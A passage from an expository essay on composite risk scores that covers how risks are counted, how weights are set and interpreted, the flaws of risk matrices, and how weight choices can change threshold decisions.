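In the 1970s, the psychiatrist Michael Rutter studied ten-year-olds from the Isle of Wight and an inner London borough, counting how many of six family adversities each child had faced: severe conflict between the parents, low social status, overcrowding or a large family, a father with a criminal record, a mother with a psychiatric disorder, and time in local authority care. According to *Cumulative Risk, Cumulative Outcome*, about 2 per cent of children with one adversity or none had a psychiatric disorder, compared with more than 20 per cent of those with four or more. The pattern was the same whichever adversities a child faced.

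In *Allostatic load as a marker of cumulative biological risk* (2001), Seeman, McEwen and colleagues followed 1,189 Americans aged 70 to 79, all in relatively good health for their age, for seven years. Allostatic load is the wear on the body from adapting to stress over many years. To estimate it, the researchers took ten measurements, including blood pressure, cholesterol, blood sugar, waist-to-hip ratio and stress hormones, and gave one point for each measurement in the riskiest quarter of the group. People with more points were more likely to die, even after the researchers allowed for social background and health at the start. The full count predicted death better than either the four hormone measurements or the other six alone.

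Both studies support the idea that problems in several areas are more dangerous than a problem in one. They are weaker evidence about *moderate* problems, because a count leaves out everything below its cut-off. Someone just outside the riskiest quarter on all ten measurements would have an allostatic load of zero. Similarly, if an assessor counted dimension scores of 0.7 or more, profile B, with five scores of 0.6, would score 0, and profile A, with one severe score, would score 1.

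Later researchers have criticised counting for other reasons. A count gives every adversity the same weight, although some seem to matter more than others. *Childhood Adversities and Psychosis Across Populations* compared people with and without psychosis in six countries. The odds of psychosis rose steadily with the number of childhood adversities, as Rutter's work would suggest. But psychological abuse was associated with 2.27 times the odds, and exclusion from school with 1.18 times, an increase that could be due to chance. Children with one kind of adversity also tended to have others, so a high count may partly reflect a shared cause, such as poverty, or one especially harmful experience that is more common among children with many adversities.

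The psychologists Katie McLaughlin and Margaret Sheridan argued in 2016 that counting adversities hides differences in how they cause harm. A child exposed to violence learns to expect danger, while a neglected child lacks stimulation and care. These experiences may affect development in different ways and call for different help, even if each adds one point to the count.

### Predicting one outcome and adding unlike harms

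All of these totals predict an outcome that researchers can count later, such as a death or a diagnosis, so the points can be tested. If a single 3 had preceded death far more often than a 2 on one sign and a 1 on another, the designers could have seen this in the Portsmouth records and changed the points. The mixture experiments also had a measurable outcome, but assessors who add a privacy score to a financial score have no shared outcome to check the sum against.

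The vital signs in NEWS also differ from the dimensions of most composite risk scores because they matter mainly as evidence of the patient's illness. If a drug slowed a pulse of 115 but left an internal bleed untreated, the total would fall and the patient would be no safer. Like the two blood tests in Hy's law, the signs are closer to repeated measurements of one hidden quantity than to separate harms.

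Even for a single outcome, a total can predict well without rising in proportion to the expected harm. Since the risk roughly doubles with each point, a patient with a total of 4 has about twice the risk of a patient with a total of 3, and a patient with a total of 5 has about four times the risk of a patient with a total of 3. Two patients with totals of 3 and 5 therefore have about 25% more combined risk than two patients with totals of 4, although the average total is 4 in both pairs. A nurse can use the total to decide whom to see first, but a manager who compared wards by their average totals could underestimate the danger on a ward with a few very sick patients.

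Evidence like this can support a composite of unlike risks if the scores also reflect a common cause. For example, a factory with mediocre scores for training, maintenance and record-keeping may be badly run, and the total might predict accidents better than the worst score does. An assessor with records of past accidents could test this as Jarvis and colleagues tested NEWS. If the total did predict accidents better, that would justify using it to decide which factories to inspect, but not to measure the combined severity of unlike harms.

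## What do the weights mean, and where do they come from?

The weights in a composite risk score usually come from someone's judgement, because different kinds of harm have no shared outcome to test the composite against. A weight in a weighted sum doesn't measure a risk's importance, although most people give the largest weight to the risk they consider most important.

### Weights as exchange rates

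Suppose privacy has a weight of 0.3 and financial harm a weight of 0.1. If the privacy score rises by 0.1, the composite rises by 0.03, and the financial score has to fall by 0.3 to bring it back down. In general, to cancel a rise of d on dimension j, the score on dimension k has to fall by

d × wⱼ / wₖ

In a weighted sum, the ratio of two weights is an exchange rate between two risks. It sets how far one risk must fall to offset a one-unit rise in the other. Munda and Nardo prove this and conclude that it is the only meaning weights can have in such a sum.

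The exchange rate between two indicators depends on their units. In Munda and Nardo's example, the designers of a sustainability index decide that one percentage point of protected species is worth 100 million euros of national income, so the ratio of the two weights is 100 million. If they measured income per person instead, the same judgement might come to 100 euros, and the ratio would fall to 100 without any change in how important they think nature and money are.

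Even if an assessor converts every measurement to a scale from 0 to 1, the exchange rate between two risks depends on the range chosen for each. For example, an assessor of payment apps might score data leaks on a range from 0 to 10 per cent of customers, and fraud on a range from 0 to 1,000 pounds lost per customer. If both weights are 0.5, one percentage point of leaks counts as much as 100 pounds of fraud losses per customer. An app with leaks affecting 4 per cent of customers and fraud losses of 800 pounds per customer has a composite of 0.60, above a threshold of 0.5.

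The assessor later extends the fraud range to 5,000 pounds to fit an extreme case. Both weights are still 0.5, but one percentage point of leaks now counts as much as 500 pounds of fraud. The same app now has a composite of 0.28 and passes. To keep the old exchange rate and the old decisions, the assessor would have to raise the weight on fraud to 0.83 and lower the composite threshold to 0.17.

Nobody can usefully answer "How important is fraud compared with privacy?" without knowing both ranges, but people answer it anyway. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995) reports two experiments in which direct ratings of importance did not change with the range. Two methods based on questions about specific changes did better, although the weights they produced still varied too little with the range.

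### Ways of setting weights

Equal weights are the simplest choice, but anyone who uses them is still judging that going from the best to the worst level is equally bad on every dimension. In the payment example, that judgement changed when the assessor widened the range of one dimension.

Another common method is to ask experts to rate importance directly. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) describes a version called budget allocation, in which each expert divides 100 tokens among the dimensions. It is quick and easy to explain, but the experts may never think about each dimension's range.

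In swing weighting, experts explicitly consider the range of each dimension. They imagine a case in which every dimension is at its worst level, choose the one they would most like to move to its best level, and give that improvement 100 points. They then score the other improvements relative to it. If three improvements get 100, 60 and 40 points, dividing each score by the total gives weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

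The starting point can bias the answers. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, describe an earlier experiment in which the correct weights were known. Swing weighting gave too much weight to the less important dimensions and too little to the more important ones, and so did a similar method that starts from the least important dimension.

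In the trade-off method, experts set exchange rates directly by comparing two cases and adjusting one until both seem equally bad. Suppose they judge leaks of 10 per cent with no fraud to be as bad as fraud losses of 600 pounds with no leaks. On the original ranges, the weight on leaks must then be 0.6 times the weight on fraud, so the weights are 0.375 for leaks and 0.625 for fraud. With n dimensions, n − 1 such judgements are enough, because the weights must sum to 1.

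Munda and Nardo consider this the only method that gives a weighted sum consistent weights. They also call it very complex and point out that it requires exact scores on a meaningful numerical scale.

Even careful trade-off questions can give different weights depending on which attribute people adjust. Sun and colleagues asked 336 people about rent, commuting distance and distance to the shops when choosing an apartment. In one version, participants adjusted the attribute they cared about most until it matched a full improvement in another. In the other, they adjusted the other attributes to match a full improvement in the one they cared about least. The average weights were 0.59, 0.27 and 0.14 in the first version and 0.55, 0.33 and 0.12 in the second. For one participant, the weight on the middle attribute differed by 0.66 between the two versions.

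The likely cause is anchoring, a tendency to stay too close to a starting value. Participants started from the worst level and seem to have stopped adjusting too soon. Sun and colleagues recommend combining both sets of questions, which gave intermediate weights for the top two attributes. The recommendation is sensible, but the intermediate weights are weak evidence that combining improves accuracy, because mixing two sets of answers tends to produce something in between and nobody knows the participants' true weights.

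Pairwise comparison breaks the task into smaller judgements. In the analytic hierarchy process, the best-known version, experts say how many times as important each dimension is as each other one, and a calculation turns these ratios into weights. The answers can conflict. For example, an expert might say that privacy is twice as important as money and money three times as important as reputation, but that privacy is four times as important as reputation, not six. Experts can at least use these conflicts to find judgements to recheck. Ten dimensions require 45 comparisons, or 17 if the experts compare only the most and least important dimensions with the rest. A larger weakness is that asking how many times as important one dimension is as another again ignores their ranges.

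An analyst with records of past outcomes can instead fit the weights to best predict those outcomes. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) describes a scheme that Austria's public employment service introduced in 2018 to score people's risk of staying unemployed. Its designers inferred the weights from historical data, and women received worse scores than men. The weights may have described the job market correctly, including its discrimination, but the data can't be used to determine whether the weights should guide decisions about whom to help.

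Of these methods, only fitting needs outcome data. Equal weights, ratings, swings, trade-offs and pairwise comparisons all encode values, even when technical experts answer the questions. Principal component analysis, a statistical method, needs neither outcome data nor value judgments. It chooses the weights that make the composite vary most between cases. Paruolo and colleagues note that such weights are hard to interpret, and there is no reason to expect them to reflect harm.

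When harms are of different kinds, it is probably best to set the weights using both data and value judgements. Data can show how likely a leak is and how many people it would affect. Deciding how large a financial loss would be as bad as that leak is a value judgement, and the people affected by the decision have at least as much right to make it as a security expert.

### Nominal and effective weights

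How much a dimension affects the differences between cases depends on how much its scores vary, as well as on its nominal weight, which is the weight in the formula. If every product scores between 0.1 and 0.2 on privacy, privacy will hardly affect their ranking, even with a large weight.

Paruolo and colleagues measure this influence with the correlation ratio, which the statistician Karl Pearson introduced in 1905. For each level of a dimension, they average the composite scores of the cases at that level. They then divide the variance of these averages by the variance of all the composite scores:

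effective weight of dimension i = Var(E[S | xᵢ]) / Var(S)

The result is the share of the variation in the composite that would disappear, on average, if dimension i were fixed. When the relationship between the dimension and the composite is linear, this share equals their squared correlation.

They illustrate this with a dean who rates staff by the plain average of their scores for publications, teaching and administration. If the three scores are unrelated but publications have seven times the variance of the others, publications account for 78 per cent of the variation in the average and teaching for 1.6 per cent. If the dean rescales the scores to equal variances, but teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7, those two each account for 66 per cent and publications for only 23 per cent. The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because correlated scores account for some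 of the same variation.

Published indices have the same problem. The table shows the results for the 2009 Human Development Index, which ranks countries, and the 2008 *Times Higher Education Supplement* ranking of universities.

| Index | Indicator | Nominal weight | Effective weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human development | Life expectancy | 33% | 80% |
| | Adult literacy | 22% | 78% |
| | School enrolment | 11% | 81% |
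| | Income per person | 33% | 84% |
| Universities | Opinion of academics | 40% | 81% |
| | Citations per staff member | 20% | 38% |
| | Staff–student ratio | 20% | 21% |
| | Opinion of recruiters | 10% | 54% |
| | International students | 5% | 16% |
| | International staff | 5% | 12% |

In the Human Development Index, enrolment has a third of the nominal weight of income but almost the same influence. Rich countries tend to have long life expectancy, high literacy and high enrolment, so each indicator ranks countries in much the same way, and Paruolo and colleagues call the weights "little more than cosmetic". In the university ranking, recruiters' opinions have half the nominal weight of the staff–student ratio but more than twice its influence. *Weights and importance in linear aggregation*, a shorter paper by Saltelli, Saisana and Paruolo, rescales the effective weights to add up to 100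 per cent. Recruiters' opinions then have a weight of 24 per cent instead of the stated 10, and the staff–student ratio has 9 per cent instead of 20.

Changing the nominal weights is not always a workable way to give each dimension its intended influence. Suppose two dimensions have equal variances and a correlation of 0.8, and the designer wants the second to have half the influence of the first. If the second has a weight of zero, the composite is simply the first dimension. The second still has a squared correlation of 0.64 with the composite, so it has 64 per cent of the first's influence. Reducing this to half would take weights of about 1.27 and −0.27, and the negative weight would make a product look safer when its second risk got worse.

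Paruolo and colleagues took five indices that use weighted averages and looked for the weights that would give each component its stated importance. For four of the five, at least one weight would have to be negative.

These results depend partly on how the paper defines stated importance. It assumes that a dimension with twice the nominal weight should have twice the influence on the variance of the composite score. But even when dimensions are unrelated and have equal variances, influence grows with the square of the weight, so doubling a weight quadruples the dimension's influence. The paper's definition therefore produces some of the mismatch between weights and influence, but it can't explain why recruiters' opinions influence the ranking more than the staff–student ratio does.

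An effective weight also depends on the group of cases being scored, so it is more useful for checking a ranking than for checking a threshold. If every product scores 0.6 on injury, injury accounts for none of the variation in the composites, but it still adds 0.6 times its weight to each one and can push a product over the threshold. For a threshold decision, the assessor therefore has to get the exchange rates right.

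### Do weights of importance need a different rule?

Munda and Nardo argue that people who want weights to express importance shouldn't use a weighted sum. In their view, a dimension's importance doesn't depend on its units or range, so the rule for combining dimensions should give the same result however someone measures them. This excludes trading points on one scale for points on another. They recommend rules based on the work of Condorcet, an eighteenth-century mathematician who studied voting.

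Such a rule compares cases two at a time. Each dimension gives its full weight to the case that is worse on it, however small the difference, or splits its weight between the two if they tie. Saltelli and colleagues agree that the weights in this procedure measure importance.

With equal weights, profile C ranks as riskier than profile B by 0.6 to 0.4, because it scores higher on three of the five dimensions. B ranks as riskier than A by 0.8 to 0.2, and C ranks as riskier than A by 0.6 to 0.4. The order from most to least risky is C, B, A, whereas the composite puts B first. An assessor who thought profile C should not have passed may prefer this order. But A's severe score of 0.9 counts no more than a score of 0.66 would, and C ranks above B even though its scores are only 0.05 higher on three dimensions and 0.5 lower on the other two.

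Munda and Nardo accept that the rule can lose information about the size of differences. Majority votes can also produce a cycle, in which the first case ranks as riskier than the second, the second than the third, and the third than the first. A vote only ranks cases against one another, so it can't be used to decide whether a single product is acceptable.

Defenders of trade-offs reply that the remedy is to ask better questions. Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, calls trade-offs that express a decision maker's values "essential" to good decisions with several objectives, and identifies twelve common mistakes in setting them. This is the better answer for a composite with a threshold, because someone who accepts one product and refuses another has made a trade-off anyway, and an explicit exchange rate can at least be criticized. Where no exchange is acceptable,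 such as money for a likely death, a single limit can rule it out.

### Labels turned into numbers

Pairwise votes work with labels such as "low", "medium" and "high" because they use only the order of the labels. Weighted averages also need the size of the steps between them. Assessors often replace the labels with 1, 2 and 3 and average those, which treats the step from low to medium as equal to the step from medium to high.

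Labels like these form an ordinal scale, which shows the order of the levels but not the distances between them. As Krisper explains, the psychologist S. S. Stevens held that addition and multiplication are undefined on such a scale. Suppose one product is high on privacy risk and low on financial risk, and another is medium on both:

| Numbers for low, medium, high | High and low | Medium and medium |
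|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 2, 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 1, 4, 5 | 3 | 4 |

All three sets of numbers preserve the order of the labels. However, the products tie under the first set, the lopsided product is worse under the second, and the balanced product is worse under the third. Whether several moderate risks outweigh one severe risk can therefore depend entirely on an arbitrary choice of numbers.

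Wall (2011), in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, reproduces a US Army table that codes likelihood from 1 to 5 and consequences from 1 to 4. Its scores match a weighted sum, with a weight of 0.4 on likelihood and 0.6 on consequences. Wall found no explanation for the weights. A "serious" outcome that is almost certain scores 3.8, just below a "catastrophic" one that is highly likely, at 4.0. Coding "serious" as 3.5 instead of 3 would raise the first score to 4.1 and reverse their order.

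A table of this kind is a risk matrix. Its rows are levels of likelihood, its columns are levels of severity, and each cell has a rating or colour. In 2008 the risk analyst Tony Cox showed that a matrix can rate larger risks below smaller ones. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, set out his simplest case. Frequency and severity each range from 0 to 1, and the true risk is their product. The matrix divides each into low and high, and rates a risk as medium if exactly one is high.

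Suppose the boundary between low and high is 0.5, and more severe events are rarer, so that frequency is always 0.75 minus severity. An event with a severity of 0.4 has a frequency of 0.35 and a risk of 0.14. Both levels are low, so the matrix rates it as low. An event with a severity of 0.6 has a frequency of 0.15 and a risk of only 0.09, but the matrix rates it as medium. Every event rated medium has a risk below 0.125, and every event rated low has a risk of at least 0.125, so choosing priorities at random would work better than following the matrix.

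Better colouring can't fully remove the problem. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains that points with equal risk lie on a downward-sloping curve, while cell borders are horizontal and vertical. Some cells will therefore always contain both larger and smaller risks than their neighbours. Cox proposed three modest conditions, including that every red risk must be larger than every green one. For a three-by-three matrix with three colours, only one colouring meets them all. It makes the whole bottom row green, so even a catastrophe gets the mildest rating if its likelihood is in the lowest category.

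It is less clear how often this matters in practice. Vatanpour and colleagues tested a matrix on twelve infections that can spread through donated blood in Canada. There was a strong tendency for the more severe infections to be less frequent. The matrix separated the low and medium risks correctly, although risks within the low category differed by a factor of 1,000. They found reversals only after adding invented cases that followed the same pattern, and concluded that matrices should inform decisions but not drive them.

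Risk matrices can also understate moderate risks that add up. Taggart and Wilke (2025), in *Warnings based on risk matrices*, consider a weather service that issues a warning if any category of rain has at least a 10 per cent chance. If moderate, severe and extreme rain each have a 9 per cent chance, the service issues no warning, although the chance of at least moderate rain is 27 per cent. It does issue one for an 11 per cent chance of moderate rain alone. They propose defining the categories as "moderate or worse", "severe or worse" and "extreme", with exact rainfall limits for each.

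That solution works because all the categories describe one quantity, rainfall. For unlike harms, an assessor can make labels usable in an average by asking experts for a midpoint, the level where going from no harm to that level is as bad as going from that level to the worst. A harm at the midpoint scores 0.5 because the experts judged it to be halfway to the worst, regardless of where "medium" appears in the list.

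## How easily does a change of weights change the decision?

Two careful panels can choose different weights for the same five risks, because the weights reflect value judgements. Their disagreement matters for a case only if it changes the decision. Whether it does depends on how close the composite score is to the threshold and how uneven the five risk scores are.

### The break-even shift

Suppose an assessor moves an amount of weight d from dimension j to dimension i. The composite loses d × xⱼ and gains d × xᵢ, so

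change in S = d(xᵢ − xⱼ)

To bring the composite from S exactly to the threshold T, the assessor has to move

d = (T − S) / (xᵢ − xⱼ)

This amount is the break-even shift. Profile C is 0.07 below the threshold, and its moderate and low scores differ by 0.55, so its break-even shift is 0.07/0.55, or about 0.13. Moving that much weight from a low-scoring dimension to a moderate one would change their weights from 0.20 each to 0.07 and 0.33. The assessor could also spread the change over several dimensions, because the case is flagged whenever the three moderate risks have a total weight of at least 0.73, up from 0.60.

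For profile A the break-even shift is 0.24/0.8, or 0.30. The assessor would have to take that weight from at least two dimensions, because no single one has enough. The single limit catches A anyway.

Profile B has a composite of 0.60 under every set of weights because its scores are all equal. In such a case, changing the weights can't change the decision, but errors in the scores can. If all five scores were 0.51, for example, scoring each risk 0.02 lower would change the decision.

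A change of weights most easily changes the decision when the scores are uneven and the composite is close to the threshold. For example, three scores of 0.65 and two of 0.3, equally weighted, give a composite of 0.51. Moving just 0.03 of weight from a high score to a low one brings it below the threshold of 0.5.

Changing the weights can change the verdict only if some scores are above the threshold and others below it, since the composite always lies between the lowest score and the highest. Most cases meet this condition. For example, if scores are independent and evenly spread from 0 to 0.7, about 81 per cent of cases have scores on both sides of a threshold of 0.5. Many of these cases, however, would need very uneven weights to change the verdict.

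### What share of possible weights would flag a case?

One way to find out is to draw the weights at random, with every set that sums to 1 equally likely. For five dimensions, this is the same as cutting a stick of length 1 at four random points and using the lengths of the five pieces as weights.

Profile A's composite is 0.1 + 0.8w, where w is the weight on the severe risk, so it reaches 0.5 only if w is at least 0.5. The first piece of the stick, whose length is w, is that long only if all four cuts fall in the second half, which has a chance of (1/2)⁴, or about 6 per cent.

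Profile C needs a total weight of at least 0.727 on its three moderate risks. The first three pieces end at the third cut, so they are long enough only if at most two of the four cuts fall before 0.727. With q = 0.727, the chance is

(1 − q)⁴ + 4q(1 − q)³ + 6q²(1 − q)² = 0.30

So 6 per cent of all possible weight sets flag profile A, 30 per cent flag C and 100 per cent flag B.

The 30 per cent figure for C depends on treating all weights as equally plausible, and it is not the probability that the case is unacceptable. Treating them as equally plausible is itself a judgement, and it gives extreme weights a lot of influence. In 31 per cent of the sets, one dimension has more than half of the total weight, which few people would defend for five serious risks. An assessor can instead allow only weights within a range that someone would defend. The table shows the share of weight sets that flag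 each profile.

| Range allowed for each weight | Profile A | Profile B | Profile C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 6% | 100% | 30% |
| 0.05 to 0.35 | 0% | 100% | 11% |
| 0.10 to 0.30 | 0% | 100% | 3% |
| 0.15 to 0.25 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

If a test varies the weights only slightly, almost any decision will look robust. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026), which scores industries on their exposure to AI, reports a test with 10,000 random sets of weights. Each weight could differ from its original value by at most 0.05, and the five industries tested moved by an average of only 0.19 places. This is good evidence that small adjustments don't matter, but it doesn't show what would happen with the very different weights a critic might choose.

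People who can't agree on a range for the weights may still agree on their order. Overall, 30 per cent of weight sets flag profile C. That share rises to 97 per cent if everyone agrees that the three moderate risks should have the three largest weights. It falls to zero if they agree that the two low-scoring risks should have the two largest, because the other three weights can then total at most 0.6.

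A useful report on profile C could therefore state that the case passes with a composite of 0.43, that 3 per cent of weight sets with each weight between 0.10 and 0.30 would flag it, and that flagging it requires at least 73 per cent of the weight to be on the first three risks. Readers who disagree with the verdict can then see how much weight they would have to give those risks.

### How far rankings move

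Designers of composite indices make many choices besides the weights. In an uncertainty analysis, they recalculate the index under many combinations of these choices and see how much the results vary. A sensitivity analysis then shows which choices cause most of the variation. Michaela Saisana, Andrea Saltelli and Stefano Tarantola proposed both as quality checks for composite indicators in 2005.

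Later tests of university rankings show how large the effects can be. *Fallacies of rankings and ratings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2013) summarizes tests of the 2008 Shanghai and *Times Higher Education Supplement* rankings. The researchers left out one of the six indicators at a time, tried four weighting methods and combined the indicators by adding them, multiplying them or applying a voting rule. They then compared each university's published rank with the interval containing 99 per cent of its simulated ranks.

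Published ranks fell outside their intervals for 54 of 503 universities in the Shanghai ranking and 250 of 400 in the other ranking. Harvard was among the top five in every simulation of the Shanghai ranking, but the University of California, San Francisco, officially 18th, could be from 6th to 100th. These changes in rank come from all the choices together, so they don't show how much the weights alone matter.

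*Maritime Connectivity Vulnerability Index* (Bouka and Moulaye Ismail, 2026) ranks 185 economies by how vulnerable their container shipping is to disruption. The index gives equal weight to poor overall connections, weak links with individual partners and dependence on a few ports. In 1,000 simulations, the researchers varied the weights, the data and the method of putting the indicators on a common scale to separate their effects.

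The simulated rankings had an average correlation of 0.997 with the original, where 1 means an identical order. But the interval containing 95 per cent of an economy's simulated ranks was 12 places wide on average, and up to 37. The weights accounted for 83 per cent of the uncertainty in the ranks, errors in the data for 16 per cent, and the choice of scale for less than 1 per cent.

Singapore had the widest interval of any well-connected economy, about 15 places on either side of 43rd. It has excellent shipping connections but relies on one port, so its rank depends heavily on the weight given to port concentration. As with profile C, uneven scores make its rank sensitive to the weights.

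Changes in rank are still only an indirect measure of whether a decision based on a threshold would change. *Modelling the risk of Japanese encephalitis virus in Victoria, Australia* describes a more direct test. The researchers raised and lowered each weight by 15 and 25 per cent, adjusted the others to keep the total at 1, and measured how much of the map changed between low, medium and high risk. Only the low- and medium-risk areas changed with historical climate data, but the high-risk areas also changed with data from 2022.

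### The case that weights matter little

Psychologists have strong evidence that people worry too much about weights. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reviews studies that compared expert predictions with weighted sums. For each study, Dawes and Bernard Corrigan had put the predictors on a common scale, set each one so that a higher value pointed to a higher outcome, and made 10,000 formulas with weights of random size.

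The table shows how well each method's predictions correlated with actual outcomes in three of the studies. The last column shows how well weights fitted to past outcomes predicted new cases.

| Outcome | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
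| Later faculty ratings in Oregon | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Random weights did better than the judges in all three studies, and equal weights did better still. Equal weights even beat fitted weights in the two studies of students. Fitted weights partly reflect chance patterns in the data used to choose them, and these don't recur in new cases. Dawes estimates that fitting weights is worthwhile only with at least 15 to 20 past cases for each predictor. The Illinois study had 90 students and ten predictors, or nine students per predictor. The psychiatric study, where fitted weights clearly did best, had 861 patients and eleven predictors.

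The mathematical reason is that accuracy changes slowly near the best weights, a property decision analysts call a "flat maximum". In *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, Wainer (1976) tried to limit the loss from using equal weights. Suppose k unrelated predictors are on a common scale, and the best weight for each is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75, with no requirement that the weights sum to 1. Wainer concluded that using 0.5 for all of them loses, on average, less than k/96 of the variation in the outcome.

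That figure is half the correct value. A value spread evenly over a range of 0.5 has a variance of 0.5²/12, or 1/48, so the expected loss is k/48. The corrected loss is still modest. Under these assumptions, with three predictors, the best weights would explain 81 per cent of the variation on average and equal weights 75 per cent.

Risk scores show similar results. *Rapid Risk Assessment Framework to Estimate Potential for Spillback at Human–Wildlife Interfaces* ranks counties by the risk that people will pass diseases to wild animals. When the researchers varied the weights, the county rankings had an average correlation with the equal-weight ranking of 0.968 for the virus that causes COVID-19 and 0.99 for mpox.

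Dawes also describes a decision that involved different kinds of harm. In the 1970s, the police in Denver wanted a new bullet, and critics objected that it would cause worse injuries. Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked ballistics experts to rate bullets on their ability to stop an attacker, the risk of serious injury and the risk to bystanders. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so the researchers weighted the three ratings equally. They found a bullet that was better than the existing one on all three measures, and the city adopted it.

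The new bullet was better than the old one in every respect, so it would have scored higher under any positive weights. This is a good reason to score the options before arguing about weights. However, Dawes notes that for eight bullets, no other bullet was at least as good on both stopping power and harm and better on one of them. Choosing among those eight required a trade-off, and different weights could have led to a different bullet.

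### Why verdicts can change when rankings barely do

A high correlation describes the whole population of cases, most of which may be far from the threshold. If two composites both follow a bell curve, their correlation determines how many of the riskiest tenth under one would drop out of the riskiest tenth under the other:

| Correlation between the composites | Share of the riskiest tenth that changes |
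|---|---|
| 0.80 | 44% |
| 0.95 | 22% |
| 0.99 | 10% |

Dawes gives an example that matches the first row. If X and Y are unrelated and have equal variances, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80. If one panel gives the second risk twice the weight of the first and another does the opposite, their overall rankings will therefore be similar, but almost half of the cases in one panel's riskiest tenth will be missing from the other's.

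The same thing happens with real risk scores. Clifton, Collister and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing agreement between different polygenic risk scores in the UK Biobank*, compared two genetic scores for breast cancer in 171,490 women. Each score is a weighted sum of genetic variants. One uses 313 variants and the other 118,388. Leaving out a variant is the same as giving it a weight of zero, so switching between the scores is a change of weights, though a much larger one than adjusting a few.

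The two scores were almost equally accurate. A model using either score and age would assign a woman who developed breast cancer a higher risk than a woman who didn't about 64 per cent of the time. But the correlation between the scores was only 0.65. Of the women in the top 5 per cent of risk by the first score, 64 per cent were not in the top 5 per cent by the second. If doctors offered extra screening to the top 5 per cent, many women would receive it under one score but not the other.

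Defenders of simple weights can reasonably reply that if both scores predict cancer equally well, a health service that screens the women with the highest scores will find about as many cancers with either one. The exact weights then matter little to the service, though they matter to an individual woman. But a composite of unlike harms has no shared outcome like cancer, so nobody can show that the cases one panel flags are as harmful overall as those another panel flags.

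Averaging over groups can also hide how much the weights affect individual rankings. *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (2026) uses an index of how exposed workers' jobs are to automation. With randomly varied weights, the rankings of individual records had an average correlation of about 0.76 with the original ranking. Rankings of larger groups were more stable because individual changes partly cancel out. An index that is reliable enough to compare groups of workers can therefore still be too sensitive to its weights for deciding which person gets help.

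With a fixed threshold, a change of weights can change the decision even when the ranking stays the same. Critics of Dawes objected that correlation ignores the consequences of wrong decisions. He replied that most social choices involve picking the best of several options, and that correlation suits these because it reflects ranks so well. This is a fair defence for choosing students or bullets, but a composite threshold is used to judge whether each case is acceptable by itself.

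*CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) scores 29 kinds of AI failure with a weighted average of six inputs. In its main example, five of the inputs describe the setting and are the same for every failure. The failures differ only in the sixth input, which combines likelihood and impact, so any positive weight on it gives the same ranking.

The published scores imply a weight of about 0.35 on that input, and 14 of the 29 failures score above 0.7. With six equal weights, only seven would. If 0.7 were the threshold, switching to equal weights would mean that half of the flagged failures would no longer be flagged, even though both sets of weights rank the failures in the same order. CORTEX includes a simulation with 10,000 runs for each failure, but it varies the inputs and not the weights, so it would not show this effect.

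*The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) rates how well prepared jurisdictions are for the possibility that AI systems could be sentient, and sorts them into tiers. Replacing its weights with equal ones moved only one jurisdiction to another tier. A more extreme test gave two of the six categories 30 per cent of the weight each and the others 10 per cent each. The new ranking still had a correlation of 0.957 with the original, but ten jurisdictions changed tier.

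California uses the CalEnviroScreen composite score to identify neighbourhoods with heavy pollution and vulnerable residents, and the results influence where public money goes. In *Mitigating Allocative Tradeoffs and Harms in an Environmental Justice Data Tool*, Huynh, Chin and colleagues (2024) estimate that being selected increased funding by 104 per cent, or 2.08 billion dollars over four years. They found the selection highly sensitive to subjective design choices and open to manipulation. An earlier version of the study estimated that 16 per cent of neighbourhoods could change status.

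### Risks that pull in opposite directions

The evidence for simple weights also depends on two conditions. First, a higher value of each predictor must predict a higher outcome. Risk scores usually meet this condition, because a higher score is worse on every dimension. Second, the predictors must tend to rise together, or at least not move in opposite directions. Wainer names positive correlation between predictors as a condition for the result, and Dawes warns that the result may not hold when correlations are negative.

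The second condition fails when reducing one risk increases another. For example, a payment app that collects more customer data may detect more fraud but expose more private information in a leak. Across many such apps, those with lower fraud risk scores would tend to have higher privacy risk scores.

The effect on the two panels' composites can be large. If X and Y have equal variances and a correlation of ρ,

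correlation of X + 2Y with 2X + Y = (4 + 5ρ) / (5 + 4ρ)

The correlation between the two composites is 0.93 if ρ is 0.5, 0.50 if ρ is −0.5, and zero if ρ is −0.8. In the last case, the panels would produce unrelated rankings from the same scores, although neither gives one risk more than twice the weight of the other.

An assessor can check for this by calculating the correlations between dimension scores in past cases. If they are clearly positive, as with the four indicators in the 2009 Human Development Index, testing the weights for cases near the threshold is probably enough. If two important risks, such as privacy and fraud, have a strong negative correlation, apps that do well on one tend to do badly on the other. Which apps pass then depends largely on the weights, so the people who set them are choosing how much privacy to give up for protection against fraud.

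## Which other rules catch several moderate risks, and at what price?

Shifting weight onto the three moderate risks makes a composite catch profile C, but an assessor can do that fairly only if they know in advance which risks will be moderate. The assessor can instead keep the weights equal and change the formula.

Profile A has one score of 0.9 and four of 0.1, B has five scores of 0.6, and C has three of 0.65 and two of 0.1. The table shows the result of each formula for each profile.

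| Rule | Acts at | A | B | C | Profiles flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.43 | B |
| Power mean, exponent 2 | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.51 | B, C |
| Geometric mean of the risk scores | 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.31 | B |
| One minus the geometric mean of the safety scores | 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.49 | B |
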